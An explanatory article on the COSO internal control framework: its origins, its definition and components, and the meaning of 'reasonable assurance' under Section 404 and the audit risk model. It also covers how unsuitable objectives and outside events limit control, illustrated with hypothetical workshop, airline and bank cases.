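# Reasonable assurance and the limits of internal control in the COSO framework

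## Internal control as COSO defines it

The COSO framework is a set of criteria that organisations use to design their internal controls and to judge whether those controls work. Internal controls are the checks that an organisation places on its own conduct, such as a second signature on a large payment, a monthly comparison of the books with the bank statement, or a board committee that questions the finance director. Most American public companies judge their controls over financial reporting against this framework. *Internal control over financial reporting* (2025), a handbook for company managers from the accounting firm KPMG, describes it as the predominant framework in practice. COSO claims that a system of internal control can provide at most reasonable assurance, a high but not complete degree of confidence that the organisation will meet its objectives, and rules out absolute assurance,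 which would mean certainty.

### Where the framework came from

The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) is made up of five American professional bodies: the American Accounting Association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, Financial Executives International, the Institute of Internal Auditors and the Institute of Management Accountants. According to COSO's website, they set up the committee in 1985 to sponsor the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting, an inquiry into the causes of such fraud. The inquiry became better known as the Treadway Commission, after its chairman, James C. Treadway Jr., a former commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates American securities markets.

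American law already required some internal control. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 required public companies to keep accurate books and maintain "internal accounting controls", meaning procedures for authorising transactions, recording them and guarding assets. Fraud continued, and the report of the National Commission on Fraudulent Financial Reporting (1987) gave one reason. Internal accounting controls dealt mainly with routine transactions that junior employees processed, whereas some of the frauds depended on estimates and judgements that senior managers made themselves. The Commission therefore argued for a broader idea of control that included the internal auditors, the board's audit committee, and the attitude to honest reporting that top managers set for everyone else.

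Two of the Commission's 49 recommendations led towards the present system. One was that the SEC should require every public company to publish a signed management report assessing the effectiveness of the company's controls. The SEC had proposed a similar rule in 1979 and withdrawn it the next year. The other recommendation urged the Commission's own sponsors to develop common guidance on internal control. Several professional bodies had studied the subject and interpreted it differently, so managers, internal auditors and outside accountants sometimes disagreed about whether a given system was adequate. A manager's statement that the company's controls were effective could therefore mean something different at each company.

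The sponsors responded with COSO's *Internal control, integrated framework* (1992), a four-volume work that the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand wrote for them. It was meant to establish one definition of internal control that would serve everybody and to provide a standard against which an organisation of any size could assess its own controls. Calls for "report cards" on internal control were growing, and COSO warned that confusion over the term would get worse if legislators wrote it into law without defining it clearly.

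The second and current edition is COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), which PwC wrote. It keeps the core of the 1992 definition and the same five components, but expands the 1992 category "reliability of financial reporting" to include non-financial and internal reports. It also turns ideas from the earlier text into seventeen explicit principles. COSO lists other changes, including fuller treatment of fraud risk, information technology and outsourced work.

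### The definition, part by part

COSO defines internal control as a process that an organisation's directors, managers and other staff carry out, and that is meant to give reasonable assurance that the organisation will meet its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. COSO deliberately made the definition broad enough to fit a bank, a charity or a government department, as well as a single division or kind of control within any of them.

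Calling internal control a process means that it consists of things people keep doing in the ordinary course of running the organisation. COSO separates policies, which state what people should do, from procedures, which are the actions that put a policy into effect. It also expects controls to work better when they are part of the normal business routine than when they are added afterwards. The 1992 edition describes internal control as a process, but its effectiveness as a condition of that process at one or more points in time. A finding that controls were effective on 31 December is therefore weak evidence about the previous June or the following March.

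The next part of the definition concerns people. A company can have an excellent manual of procedures and still have poor control if people don't follow it. COSO assigns responsibilities from the board downwards. Directors oversee the system, the chief executive is ultimately responsible for it, and nearly every employee either produces information that it uses or takes some action that it needs. Outside auditors may give the board useful information, but COSO holds that they are neither part of a company's internal control nor responsible for it.

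The definition also refers to objectives, because control has to be control over something. Managers must choose objectives before they can identify the threats to them, and must identify the threats before they can select controls. The effectiveness of a company's controls therefore has to be judged against a particular objective. For example, a retailer's controls might keep its accounts faultless but fail to stop it from breaking employment law every week.

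The last element of the definition is reasonable assurance, which is meant for senior managers and the board, not investors. When an outside auditor gives investors reasonable assurance about a company's accounts, the term refers to the auditor's own confidence, based on the auditor's work.

### Objectives and components

COSO sorts objectives into three categories:

- Operations objectives concern how effectively and efficiently the organisation works, including its financial performance and the protection of its assets against loss.
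- Reporting objectives concern the reliability, timeliness and transparency of reports, whether financial or not, and whether for outsiders or for internal use.
- Compliance objectives concern obedience to the laws and regulations that apply to the organisation.

The categories of objectives overlap. Theft from a warehouse is a failure of operations, and if nobody notices it before the end of the year, it also leaves the stock figure in the accounts too high. For operations objectives that depend on outside events, COSO says internal control can give reasonable assurance only that managers and the board will learn in good time how far the organisation has progressed towards them.

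Five components make up the system that serves these objectives:

- The control environment is the organisation's standards, structures and ethical tone, which the board and senior managers set.
- Risk assessment is the work of identifying what could prevent the organisation from meeting its objectives and deciding how to respond.
- Control activities are the specific actions, such as approvals and reconciliations, that reduce those risks.
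- Information and communication covers the flow of reliable information to the people who need it in order to carry out controls.
- Monitoring activities are the evaluations by which the organisation finds out whether the other components, and the monitoring itself, are working.

Under COSO, an organisation can call its internal control effective only if each of the five components is "present and functioning" and all five work together as one system. A component is "present" if the organisation has designed it and put it in place, and "functioning" if it continues to operate in practice. For example, a rule that two directors must sign every large contract is present once the board adopts it, but it stops functioning when one of them habitually signs blank forms. An organisation with a major deficiency in any component cannot conclude that its internal control is effective, so strong approvals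 and reconciliations cannot make up for a corrupt control environment.

Managers and directors decide how much control is enough, since COSO's definition does not set a fixed list of controls. Two companies in the same business may reasonably decide differently. A small company may run its system informally and still have effective control.

### One payment through a small company

Control activities are the most tangible of the five components, and a single purchase shows how they work. In a hypothetical furniture workshop with fifteen staff, the production manager enters an order for 200 oak boards at $40 each, or $8,000 in all. The workshop's purchasing software accepts orders only to suppliers on an approved list, fills in the price from a file the owner has checked, and holds the order until the owner approves it. A week later the storekeeper counts the delivery and records 180 boards,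 but the supplier sends an invoice for 200.

When the bookkeeper enters the invoice, the software compares it with the order and the storekeeper's record of the delivery. Accountants call this a three-way match. The invoice is $800 too high, which is more than the owner allows, so the software blocks it. The bookkeeper calls the supplier, a corrected invoice for $7,200 arrives and passes the match, and the owner releases the payment through the bank's website.

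All the checks so far are preventive controls, which stop an error or a fraud before it takes effect. They follow the purchasing controls in COSO's worked example about a sporting goods manufacturer, Go Rite Sports. There too, the software blocks any order to an unapproved supplier and any invoice that fails the three-way match by more than a set amount. A manager reviews a report of the blocked invoices every day.

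Now suppose the owner, unsure whether the bank's website has responded, presses the button again and the bank pays the supplier $7,200 twice. The three-way match cannot catch this because the order has been settled and the paperwork matches. At the end of the month, the office manager compares the bank statement with the ledger, finds two withdrawals but only one recorded payment, and asks the supplier for a refund. This kind of reconciliation is a detective control, which finds an error or fraud that has already happened. By then the money has left the workshop's account, and getting it back depends on the supplier's honesty and solvency.

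Most organisations need both preventive and detective controls, and the balance between them affects the amount of work. In another of COSO's examples, a university reviews its controls and finds that it relies too heavily on detective ones. Staff spend much of their time correcting mistakes made earlier in the process, which slows transactions. The university responds by adding automated checks and approvals at the start of transactions.

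The workshop has also divided the purchase among several people. The production manager orders, the owner approves and pays, the storekeeper counts, the bookkeeper records, and the office manager reconciles. This is segregation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person can both commit and conceal an error or fraud. A bookkeeper who could also add suppliers to the approved list, release payments and reconcile the bank account could invent a timber merchant, enter its invoices, pay them into a private account and tick them off at the end of the month. The records would agree with one another because the bookkeeper had written all of them. If the office manager does the reconciliation instead, someone with no reason to hide an unfamiliar payee will see it. If the owner controls the supplier list, the bookkeeper probably can't get the invented merchant onto it.

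Fifteen people are enough to segregate duties this way. A business with only an owner and one bookkeeper is too small to do so, and COSO does not require it. Where segregation is impractical, managers should choose an alternative control that addresses the same risk. For example, the owner might have the bank statements sent to her home and check the payees before the bookkeeper sees them.

### Reporting on controls under Section 404

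Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 legally requires the management report that the Treadway Commission had wanted. The management of a public company must state in each annual report whether the company's internal control over financial reporting was effective at the end of its financial year. At larger companies an independent auditor must also examine those controls and give an opinion on them, which is known as a control audit. Managers and auditors both need criteria for the judgement, and KPMG notes that these typically come from the COSO framework. They use only part of the framework because Section 404 is about financial reporting, so a favourable report does not cover whether the company's factories are safe or its strategy is sound.

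The most important finding in such a report is a material weakness, which is a deficiency in control, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. A misstatement is material when it is important enough to affect the decisions of a reasonable investor. Management cannot describe the company's controls as effective if there is even one material weakness. The test is what could go wrong, so a listed company that never reconciled its main bank accounts could have a material weakness even in a year when every figure it published was correct.

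A restatement, by contrast, corrects an error that did occur in financial statements a company has already published. Material weaknesses and restatements often have a common cause, but either can occur without the other. A company may disclose a material weakness, fix it and never have to correct a published figure. It may also have to restate its accounts for a year in which both its managers and its auditor had reported that the controls were effective.

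## What reasonable assurance means

A company's managers and auditor claim only reasonable assurance when they report that its controls are effective, so their reports may have been sound even if the company later restates its accounts for that year. American auditors had been using the phrase for more than twenty years when COSO adopted it in 1992, and Congress had already put it into an anti-bribery law.

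### From auditing guidance to federal law

In 1970 a committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) was revising its guidance on how auditors should evaluate a client's controls. Stringer (1970) presented the committee's draft in *Conceptual Aspects of Internal Control Evaluation* and explained that the existing definition of accounting controls was too broad. It included controls for the "safeguarding of assets", which a reader could interpret to cover almost any business decision. On that reading, a company that priced a product too low had failed to protect its assets and so had poor accounting controls.

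The committee narrowed the definition to the handling of transactions. It defined accounting controls as the procedures and records "designed to provide reasonable assurance" that staff carry out only the transactions management has authorised, record them well enough to prepare proper financial statements and account for assets, and at reasonable intervals compare the recorded assets with those that exist.

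Stringer used the word "reasonable" because the benefits of a control should justify its cost. For example, it may make sense to count the cash every day but not the whole stock. He dealt separately with how controls fail. Staff misunderstand instructions, make poor judgments, or get careless or tired. Employees can defeat a segregation of duties by colluding, and procedures that enforce management's wishes may be useless against management itself. These are four of the six limits that COSO lists today. The other two, unsuitable objectives and outside events, hardly applied to a definition that left out business decisions.

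An earlier AICPA statement, which Stringer quoted, had already used the phrase in another sense, to describe the auditor's assurance. It required auditors to have "a reasonable degree of assurance" that a client's procedures were in use and operating as planned.

Congress adopted the language in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, after the SEC found American companies making questionable payments to foreign officials and falsifying their books. The accounting provisions, which appear in their present form in the Federal Reserve's *Section 13—Periodical and Other Reports*, require a public company to have internal accounting controls "sufficient to provide reasonable assurances" on four points. Three closely follow the AICPA committee's draft, and the fourth is that nobody gets access to assets without management's authorisation.

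The Senate's version of the bill called for "adequate" systems of control. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *1977 Legislative History* (1977), negotiators from the two chambers removed the word as unnecessary because the bill already specified what the controls had to do. That left "reasonable assurances" as the law's main measure of how well the controls had to work.

### The "prudent officials" test

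Many executives found this measure alarmingly loose. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, looked into their complaints. It reported that critics called the accounting provisions vague and that businesses thought compliance unreasonable without a materiality standard (GAO, 1981). Such a standard would have exempted lapses too small to matter to investors.

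Harold Williams, the chairman of the SEC, had rejected that idea two months earlier in a speech that his fellow commissioners had approved as a statement of policy. Williams (1981), in *The Accounting Provisions of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, pointed out that a payment by a public company might have to reach millions of dollars to be material. Most of the slush funds and questionable payments that had moved Congress to act were far smaller, so controls designed to catch only material sums would have missed them.

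Williams preferred reasonableness because it adjusts to circumstances. A dealer in jewels needs more elaborate stock records than a dealer in cement. A company may choose a control that is reasonable in its situation even if a more effective one is available, and it should not ordinarily spend thousands of dollars to save hundreds. The Act also did not make a company the guarantor of everything its employees did. Williams said that even under the best system, a bookkeeper could post an entry wrongly and a dishonest employee could falsify a record.

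Congress never added the materiality threshold, but in 1988 it defined reasonable assurance as the degree of assurance that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". The conference report on the amendment, which the SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2007) quotes, explained that this did not mean "an unrealistic degree of exactitude or precision" and listed the costs of compliance among the factors to weigh.

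Under this test, a company needs as much checking as careful officers would want in their own affairs. The SEC treats reasonableness as objective, so a manager who is casual about money cannot lower the standard. Two careful people may still choose different controls, and the SEC accepts a range of judgements. Its *Staff Statement on Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2005) describes a "zone of reasonable conduct" and suggests that a company will rarely have only one acceptable choice.

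The SEC applies the same definition to Section 404 reports, although these reports have a narrower subject. Suppose a regional manager at a company with $5 billion in annual sales pays a $40,000 bribe and records it as a consultant's fee. The company might have no material weakness, and its Section 404 report might be correct, but the control lapse that allowed the bribe could still put the company in breach of the 1977 Act.

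### Why COSO rules out absolute assurance

The AICPA's committee had applied the phrase "reasonable assurance" only to transactions and the records of them. COSO extended it to an organisation's objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. In the 1992 edition of *Internal Control*, COSO also wrote that some people unrealistically believed internal control could ensure a company's success, or at least its survival, as well as reliable reports and lawful conduct. Controls cannot turn a poor manager into a good one, and they have no power over competitors or government policy.

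The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board (ASB) soon proposed replacing its own description of internal control with COSO's new definition. The COSO definition appears in *AU Section 319*, a standard now in the archive of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to regulate the auditors of public companies.

In the 2013 edition, COSO gives two reasons why internal control cannot provide absolute assurance. First, some events and conditions are beyond management's control. The furniture workshop described earlier could keep perfect purchasing records and still miss its sales target because a storm closed the port where its oak arrives. Second, no system of control always works as intended. On a busy afternoon, the storekeeper might count 180 boards as 200, and the invoice for 200 boards would then pass the three-way match.

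The owner can reduce miscounts, for example by asking another employee to recount large deliveries, but no purchasing control can keep the port open. At most, she can use her controls to find out quickly that the oak is late, so that she can look for another supplier or warn her customers.

COSO gives six reasons why internal control can fall short:

- The organisation's objectives may be unsuitable in the first place.
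- The people making decisions may judge badly or with bias.
- People make simple mistakes, and controls break down as a result.
- Managers can override controls.
- Managers, other staff or outsiders can get round controls by colluding.
- Events outside the organisation may defeat its plans.

Internal control can fail because of bad judgement, simple mistakes, override or collusion. Unsuitable objectives are harder to classify. Managers choose objectives before internal control begins, so COSO treats that choice as part of managing the organisation rather than part of internal control. A sound system can therefore work towards an unsuitable objective. The 1992 text also listed limited resources as a constraint on control. The 2013 edition leaves them out of its six-item list but still discusses costs and benefits elsewhere.

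COSO says that none of this means controls will fail often, and it gives two reasons. Some controls serve several objectives or principles at once, which lowers the risk of missing any one of them, and most of people's daily work is already aimed at the organisation's goals. In a hypothetical case of overlapping controls, an approval stops nine in ten improper payments and the bank reconciliation catches nine in ten of the rest, so only one in a hundred escapes both. More would escape if something could defeat both controls at once, such as a manager with authority over the employees who perform them.

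COSO gives no failure rate. It says that failures need not be frequent, but this is an expectation about well-run systems, and the only way to measure its accuracy is to examine what later happened at companies with clean control reports.

### Whose assurance it is

A company's annual report may rest on three different claims of reasonable assurance. COSO's definition covers the assurance a control system gives the board and senior managers.

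Under Section 404, managers then tell investors that the company's controls provide such assurance over financial reporting. Managers need evidence for this conclusion, and the SEC lets them vary the evidence with the risk. They may rely on self-assessments by staff where the risk is low, but should test more extensively where a serious misstatement is more likely.

When auditors claim reasonable assurance, they are describing their own work. The PCAOB's first standard for control audits, which appears in full in the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking* (2004), required auditors to obtain reasonable assurance that no material weakness existed on the date of management's assessment. The PCAOB noted that an auditor's assurance has limits beyond those of the controls, because auditors test samples and have to use judgement. It also barred managers from using the auditor's procedures as part of the basis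 for their own conclusion.

An auditor who gives a favourable opinion on internal control is reasonably sure that the system gives managers reasonable assurance. That opinion may be mistaken because the auditor missed a material weakness. Even if the auditor is right about the controls, a material misstatement may get through because of one of COSO's six limits. An investor who loses money usually cannot tell at first which of these has happened, since the published accounts are wrong in both cases.

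### Reasonable and limited assurance

The PCAOB described reasonable assurance in 2004 as "a high level of assurance", though not an absolute one, and the SEC's staff used the same words a year later. American auditing standards still describe it as high. The PCAOB has since replaced its 2004 standard, but the current one, *AS 2201*, also requires auditors to obtain reasonable assurance about whether material weaknesses exist.

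Limited assurance is a lower level of confidence than reasonable assurance. An accountant gives it after a review, which is narrower than an audit. In a review, the accountant mostly questions managers and looks for figures that seem unusual. In an audit, the accountant must also obtain evidence that supports what the managers say. Auditors review the quarterly accounts of American public companies but do not audit them.

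Suppose that the furniture workshop's accounts show timber worth $90,000, and a bank wants some assurance about the accounts before it makes a loan. An accountant doing a review might ask the owner how her staff counted the timber, and compare the total with last year's figure and with recent sales. If nothing looked strange, the accountant would report that they were not aware of any corrections the accounts needed. An auditor would normally watch the count, recount some of the stacks and trace the prices to invoices, and would then give an opinion that the accounts are fairly presented. If the owner had invented a stack of walnut worth $10,000, the reviewer might accept a plausible explanation, but the auditor would have a good chance of discovering that the stack did not exist.

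The wording of the two conclusions reflects this difference in evidence. How far a reader can rely on "I found no sign of a problem" depends on how thorough the search was.

### How high is "high"?

The closest auditors come to putting a number on their assurance is the audit risk model. The PCAOB's *AU Section 312*, an older standard, defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor unknowingly fails to modify the opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. The model breaks this risk into three factors:

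audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement would arise if the company had no controls to stop it. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent or catch that misstatement. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests would also miss it. The auditor can assess inherent and control risk but can change only detection risk, by testing more or less.

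Imagine an auditor examining the stock of a furniture retailer. Thousands of items sit in dozens of shops, so the auditor puts inherent risk at 80%. Control risk is 50%, because the retailer counts its stock regularly but corrects its records slowly. Together these give a 40% chance that the stock figure is materially wrong when the auditor arrives. If the auditor wants an audit risk of no more than 5%, the tests can have a detection risk of at most 5% ÷ 40%, or 12.5%. Better or worse controls would change the amount of testing:

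| Control risk | Chance of a material misstatement before the audit | Highest detection risk for a 5% audit risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 31.25% |
| 50% | 40% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 80% | 6.25% |

Investors get 95% assurance from this auditor only if companies correct all the errors the auditor finds. Take 100 retailers like the one with a 50% control risk. Forty have a material misstatement in their draft accounts, and the auditor finds 35 of these and misses five. If all 35 companies correct their figures, all 100 publish accounts with clean opinions, and five of those opinions are wrong. If none does, the auditor withholds a clean opinion from the 35, and five of the remaining 65 clean opinions, or nearly 8%, are wrong.

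The percentages are also less reliable than they look, because an auditor has no table in which to look up a retailer's inherent risk. Many auditors use words such as "high" and "low" instead of numbers. Multiplying the risks can also mislead, because a finance director who has got a false figure past the company's controls may also forge documents for the auditor. Detection risk is therefore likely to be higher when the controls have failed through fraud. The model helps auditors decide how much work to do, but it does not measure how often audits are wrong.

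It also doesn't set a pass mark for the company's controls. In the 2004 standard that the SEC published, the PCAOB took reasonable assurance to mean that there was only a "remote likelihood" that controls would miss a material misstatement. It borrowed "remote" from an accounting rule on lawsuits and other uncertain losses, where it means that the chance is slight. Even the retailer with the best controls in the table has a 16% chance of a material misstatement before the audit, which few people would call slight. The current definition of a material weakness uses "reasonable possibility" instead, but the threshold seems to be much the same, because the accounting rule uses "reasonably possible" for a chance that is more than remote but less than likely.

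No American standard sets a required percentage for any of these words. If "remote" means 1%, about ten of every 1,000 companies with effective controls could have a material misstatement each year that their controls missed. If it means 5%, there could be 50. Both figures fit the ordinary meaning of the word. Managers often use percentages to decide which accounts are large enough to examine. The SEC's staff accepted this as a starting point, but such a threshold measures the size of an account, not anyone's confidence in it.

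The "prudent officials" test allows for cost, which makes it harder to set a single number for reasonable assurance. A prudent person may accept a fairly large risk if removing it would be very expensive. Section 404 limits that freedom for financial reporting. Managers cannot call the controls effective if the remaining risk amounts to a material weakness, even if it was sensible to save the money.

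### Whether the claim can be proved wrong

Because reasonable assurance has no numerical threshold, critics could object that nothing could ever refute a claim of it. If even an effective system may fail, then after any fraud both the managers and the auditor can say that they promised only reasonable assurance. In 1992 corporate executives had almost the opposite worry, according to COSO's *Internal Control*. They were concerned about how regulators might interpret a claim of reasonable assurance in hindsight, after an alleged control failure. COSO also acknowledged that people who accepted the concept could still disagree about what it meant.

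Both worries come from judging the claim by one outcome. Neither a single misstatement nor a single clean year can show whether misstatements are unlikely. But an examiner can check whether the control existed, whether it could have stopped the error in question, and whether anyone carried it out. If the workshop's owner reports that she approves every order, and half of the orders show no approval, her report is false even if nobody has stolen anything.

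It is harder to decide whether controls that existed and operated were enough. Here the standard rests on professional judgement and precedent. Williams called reasonableness "a familiar legal concept" that depends on all the facts and circumstances, and the law uses it in many other places. To decide whether a driver took reasonable care, a court compares the driver's conduct with that of careful drivers and looks at how earlier courts decided similar cases. It does not first have to decide what probability of a crash is acceptable. Williams suggested a similar comparison for controls when he said that the 1977 Act was meant to bring weaker companies up to the standards of "their better managed peers".

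This partly answers the objection by explaining how an examiner can reject a particular company's controls as unreasonable, and the SEC's staff did say that the zone of reasonable conduct was "not unlimited". But investors still don't know how much risk is left when a company stays inside the zone. If most companies in an industry check their inventory badly, one of them can match its peers and still publish the wrong figure. Measuring the remaining risk requires following many companies to see, for instance, whether those with clean control reports restate their accounts less often than those that disclosed material weaknesses.

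Precedent also takes time to build up. When Williams spoke in January 1981, the accounting provisions had been in force for three years, and every case the SEC had brought under them also involved other violations of the law. Managers could learn from those cases to avoid slush funds and false records, but the cases were much less help to an honest company trying to work out whether its ordinary controls were good enough.

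## Unsuitable objectives and events outside the organisation

COSO lists six limits of internal control. Two of them, unsuitable objectives and outside events, arise outside the control system, so either can harm a company even when all its controls work.

### Choosing an objective and controlling towards it

COSO divides the work on objectives into four steps and places only the last two inside internal control. First, outside bodies establish any applicable rules, such as accounting standards. Managers then set the organisation's own objectives as part of its strategic planning. Internal control begins at the third step, when managers specify those objectives, which means stating them precisely enough to measure, checking that they are suitable and telling staff about them. Staff then use the specified objectives to work out what could go wrong.

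One of COSO's examples is a company that aims to turn over its stock twelve times a year, knowing that lower stock may leave more customers waiting for their orders. Suppose the owner of the furniture workshop adopts the same target. She uses $360,000 of timber a year and holds $90,000, so she turns her stock over four times. To reach twelve, she must cut her average stock to $30,000, and she sets the purchasing software to reject any order that would take it higher. The software enforces this limit every time, but the workshop keeps running out of oak, and customers tired of waiting for their tables buy them elsewhere.

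Internal control can help prevent this. COSO expects operating managers to assess whether the stock target suits the business and, if it doesn't, to tell the people who set it. Internal control has failed if the production manager sees the delays growing and says nothing, but it has worked if he warns the owner and she keeps the target anyway, because the fault then lies in the objective.

COSO suggests that managers test an objective's suitability by asking whether it fits the organisation's strategy and the law, whether it is measurable and attainable, and whether anyone has stated how far results may vary from it. These tests should catch vague, illegal or impossible objectives, but are less likely to catch an unwise one that is clear, lawful and attainable, like the workshop's.

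When COSO revised the framework, some respondents wanted to make objective-setting a component of internal control, and others wanted a separate category for strategic objectives. COSO rejected both. It argued that strategic objectives would bring in further concepts such as risk appetite, the amount of risk an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its mission. It preferred to leave these to its separate framework for enterprise risk management, which has a component for setting objectives.

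If COSO had included the choice of goals in internal control, it would have needed a standard for a good strategy. COSO points out that informed and competent people may choose different objectives; for example, one company adopts new technology early and another waits. An examiner can check whether the workshop's stock stays below $30,000, but COSO's framework has no criterion for deciding whether the limit should have been $60,000. Leaving out the choice of goals therefore makes effectiveness easier to judge, but it also makes that judgement less informative about the company's prospects.

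### Weak boards and unrealistic goals

COSO warns that internal control depends on two processes outside it: how an organisation selects, develops and evaluates its directors, and how it sets its objectives. Weakness in either may prevent effective internal control, even if the individual checks work.

Under COSO, internal control includes having independent directors who carry out their oversight, but excludes many of the decisions they make, such as approving the organisation's mission. Suppose a chief executive fills the board with friends who don't understand the business. Each month the finance staff send the directors an accurate report showing that a new division loses money on every sale. The checks behind the report have worked, but no director asks about the losses and the division carries on.

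An organisation that sets its goals carelessly is less able to recognise a bad one when staff report concerns about it. An unrealistic goal can also lead people to bypass other controls. For example, a sales target that nobody can meet honestly gives people a motive to falsify records. In a 2012 draft of the revised framework, COSO listed unrealistic budgets among the reasons managers override controls and inflate reported earnings.

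### Assurance of achievement and assurance of awareness

In COSO's framework, outside events limit the assurance that internal control can give for some types of objective more than for others. In the 1992 edition, COSO said that internal control could give reasonable assurance of achieving reliable financial reporting and compliance with the law, because success there depends on activities within the company's control. Operating results also depend on customers, competitors and the weather. Control over operations therefore counted as effective if managers and directors had reasonable assurance that they understood how far the company was achieving its operating objectives, even if it missed every target.

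The 2013 edition still offers only this weaker assurance for operations objectives that outside events could stop an organisation from meeting. COSO gives the example of an airline that wants 90% of its flights to depart on time. Hurricanes and snowstorms are beyond its managers' control and could have a large effect on the result, so internal control cannot give reasonable assurance that the airline will reach 90%. It can give reasonable assurance that managers and the board will learn in time how much progress the airline is making towards that figure.

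Better control would not be enough, because weather would still delay flights even if the airline made no mistakes. Suppose the airline operates 100,000 flights a year, and its own mistakes, such as late crews and slow baggage loading, delay 5,000 of them. Bad weather delays another 3,000 in a mild year and 12,000 in a severe one.

| | Mild year | Severe year |
|---|---|---|
| On time with the airline's present controls | 92% | 83% |
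| On time if the airline made no mistakes at all | 97% | 88% |

The airline has the same controls in both years but meets its objective only in the mild one. In the severe year, it would fall two points short even if it controlled its own work perfectly.

Awareness is still useful to the board. From a weekly count of delays, sorted by cause, directors could learn in February that the airline is likely to miss its 90% target, and whether snow or late crews are mainly responsible. They could then pay for spare aircraft or allow more time between flights. If they received the count only after the year had ended, internal control would have failed to provide even the weaker assurance that the board will learn of progress in time to act.

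Even favourable outside events can cause an organisation to miss some of its objectives. COSO describes a company that plans production for sales of 1,000 units and receives orders for 1,500. The company exceeds its sales objective, but it may have to pay for overtime and keep customers waiting, so it could miss its cost and service objectives.

People in an organisation can still be at fault when an outside event causes a failure. Under its risk assessment component, COSO requires managers to consider how changes in the external environment could make their controls ineffective. An airline that had never planned for snow would have a weakness in its risk assessment, even though no control could have stopped the snow.

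### What the 2013 edition changed

COSO reached its new position after two rounds of public comment. The first draft was open for comment from December 2011 to March 2012 and, according to COSO, received 96 letters and more than 100 survey responses. Some respondents asked COSO to reconsider whether anyone could measure the achievement of operations objectives.

SAP's *how to assess the effectiveness of internal control* (2012), a post on the software company's blog site, objected that the draft's explanation of reasonable assurance acknowledged factors outside the control system but did not discuss whether the remaining risk to an objective was acceptable.

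In the second draft, from September 2012, COSO tried to distinguish two kinds of assurance by whether an external standard existed. An organisation that followed such a standard, for example on quality or information processing, could have reasonable assurance of achieving its objectives for efficient and effective operations. Without one, it might have assurance only of knowing its progress. The test was awkward because a factory can fully follow a recognised quality standard and still lose a month's production to a flood.

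Other comments pointed to a better test. As COSO summarises them, some respondents argued that internal control could give reasonable assurance of achieving an operations objective if the objective was clear enough and outside events were either insignificant or manageable. COSO accepted the argument. The final edition allows for assurance of achievement in two situations:

- Outside events are unlikely to have a significant impact on the objective.
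- The organisation can reasonably predict the nature and timing of such events and reduce their impact to an acceptable level.

COSO's example is an objective to service equipment after every 500 hours of operation. Managers can schedule the work, hire the mechanics and check the logs, so they largely control the result. COSO acknowledges that a pandemic could leave too few staff to do the servicing, but treats this as unlikely. A pandemic came seven years later. Reasonable assurance leaves room for unlikely events, so this does not prove the judgement wrong, but it shows how much the stronger promise depends on someone's estimate of what is unlikely.

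The type of objective does not by itself determine whether internal control can provide reasonable assurance of achieving it. COSO gives return on investment as an example of a goal that may be beyond an organisation's control, yet its answers to common questions about the new edition (COSO, 2013) include financial performance among the objectives whose achievement internal control may be able to assure. A landlord with long leases and reliable tenants might have reasonable assurance of its income for next year, while a company drilling for oil in unexplored territory would not.

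The word "acceptable" also gives managers some influence over which kind of assurance they receive. If the airline's directors decided that 80% of flights on time was good enough, the airline would meet its objective in both the mild and the severe year. It could then plausibly claim reasonable assurance of achievement without improving any of its controls. COSO treats setting such tolerances as a decision outside internal control, so a reader told that an objective is assured also needs to know how demanding it was.

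### Safe operations

COSO lists "maintaining safe operations", along with return on investment and market share, as an objective that is not always within an organisation's control. Safety was a late addition, replacing "entry into new product lines", which appeared in both the 1992 edition and the September 2012 draft.

If an outside event such as a bird strike could cause a serious accident, and an airline cannot reduce that danger to an acceptable level, effective internal control does not give its directors reasonable assurance that operations will be safe. They can still have reasonable assurance that mechanics service every aircraft on schedule and that the airline complies with aviation law, both of which make an accident less likely.

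Awareness is also harder to achieve for safety than for punctuality. The airline records thousands of departure times a week, so a decline in punctuality soon shows up in the figures. Serious accidents are so rare that even a careless airline may go years without one. To learn in time that operations have become unsafe, the board needs earlier signs, such as near misses, overdue repairs and pilots' reports of fatigue. How much assurance these signs can give depends on how closely they are related to real danger.

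### A bank with accurate accounts

An unsuitable objective can be hard to tell from an outside event or an ordinary control failure. A hypothetical bank has taken $10 billion in deposits, on which it pays 1% interest, and put the money into ten-year government bonds that pay 2%, so it earns $100 million a year. Then interest rates rise. The bank must pay 4% to keep its depositors, so it loses $200 million a year. New ten-year bonds pay 5%, so the old ones would sell for about $7.7 billion. The bank's accounts report all of this correctly and on time.

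The controls over financial reporting did not fail, and the bank could properly report under Section 404 that they were effective. No one stole the bank's assets either. COSO treats losses from poor business decisions, such as lending to bad risks, as a matter of broader operations objectives rather than safeguarding assets. A loss from buying the wrong bonds with proper authority seems to be of the same kind.

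COSO withholds assurance of achievement only where an outside event may have a significant impact that the organisation cannot reduce to an acceptable level. The bank's managers did not control the rise in interest rates, but they could have reduced its impact by buying bonds with shorter terms or paying another institution to take on some of the risk. They could have done either without knowing when rates would rise. The bank had chosen to be exposed to higher rates, although the rise determined when the loss came.

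Whether that choice was a bad objective or a control failure depends on what the directors knew and decided beforehand. Suppose they had seen an estimate that a three-point rise in interest rates would reduce the bonds' value by $2.3 billion, and had accepted the risk for the extra income. Under COSO, setting the acceptable level of risk and choosing how to respond to a risk are not part of internal control. The directors would therefore have made a bad strategic decision, but internal control would have made them aware of the risk, as it is meant to.

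If the bank's board had set a limit of $500 million on such losses, and the treasurer had exceeded it for a year without anyone measuring the exposure, internal control over operations would have failed, even if the published accounts were accurate. It would also have failed if staff had calculated the exposure but the board had received the figure six months late.

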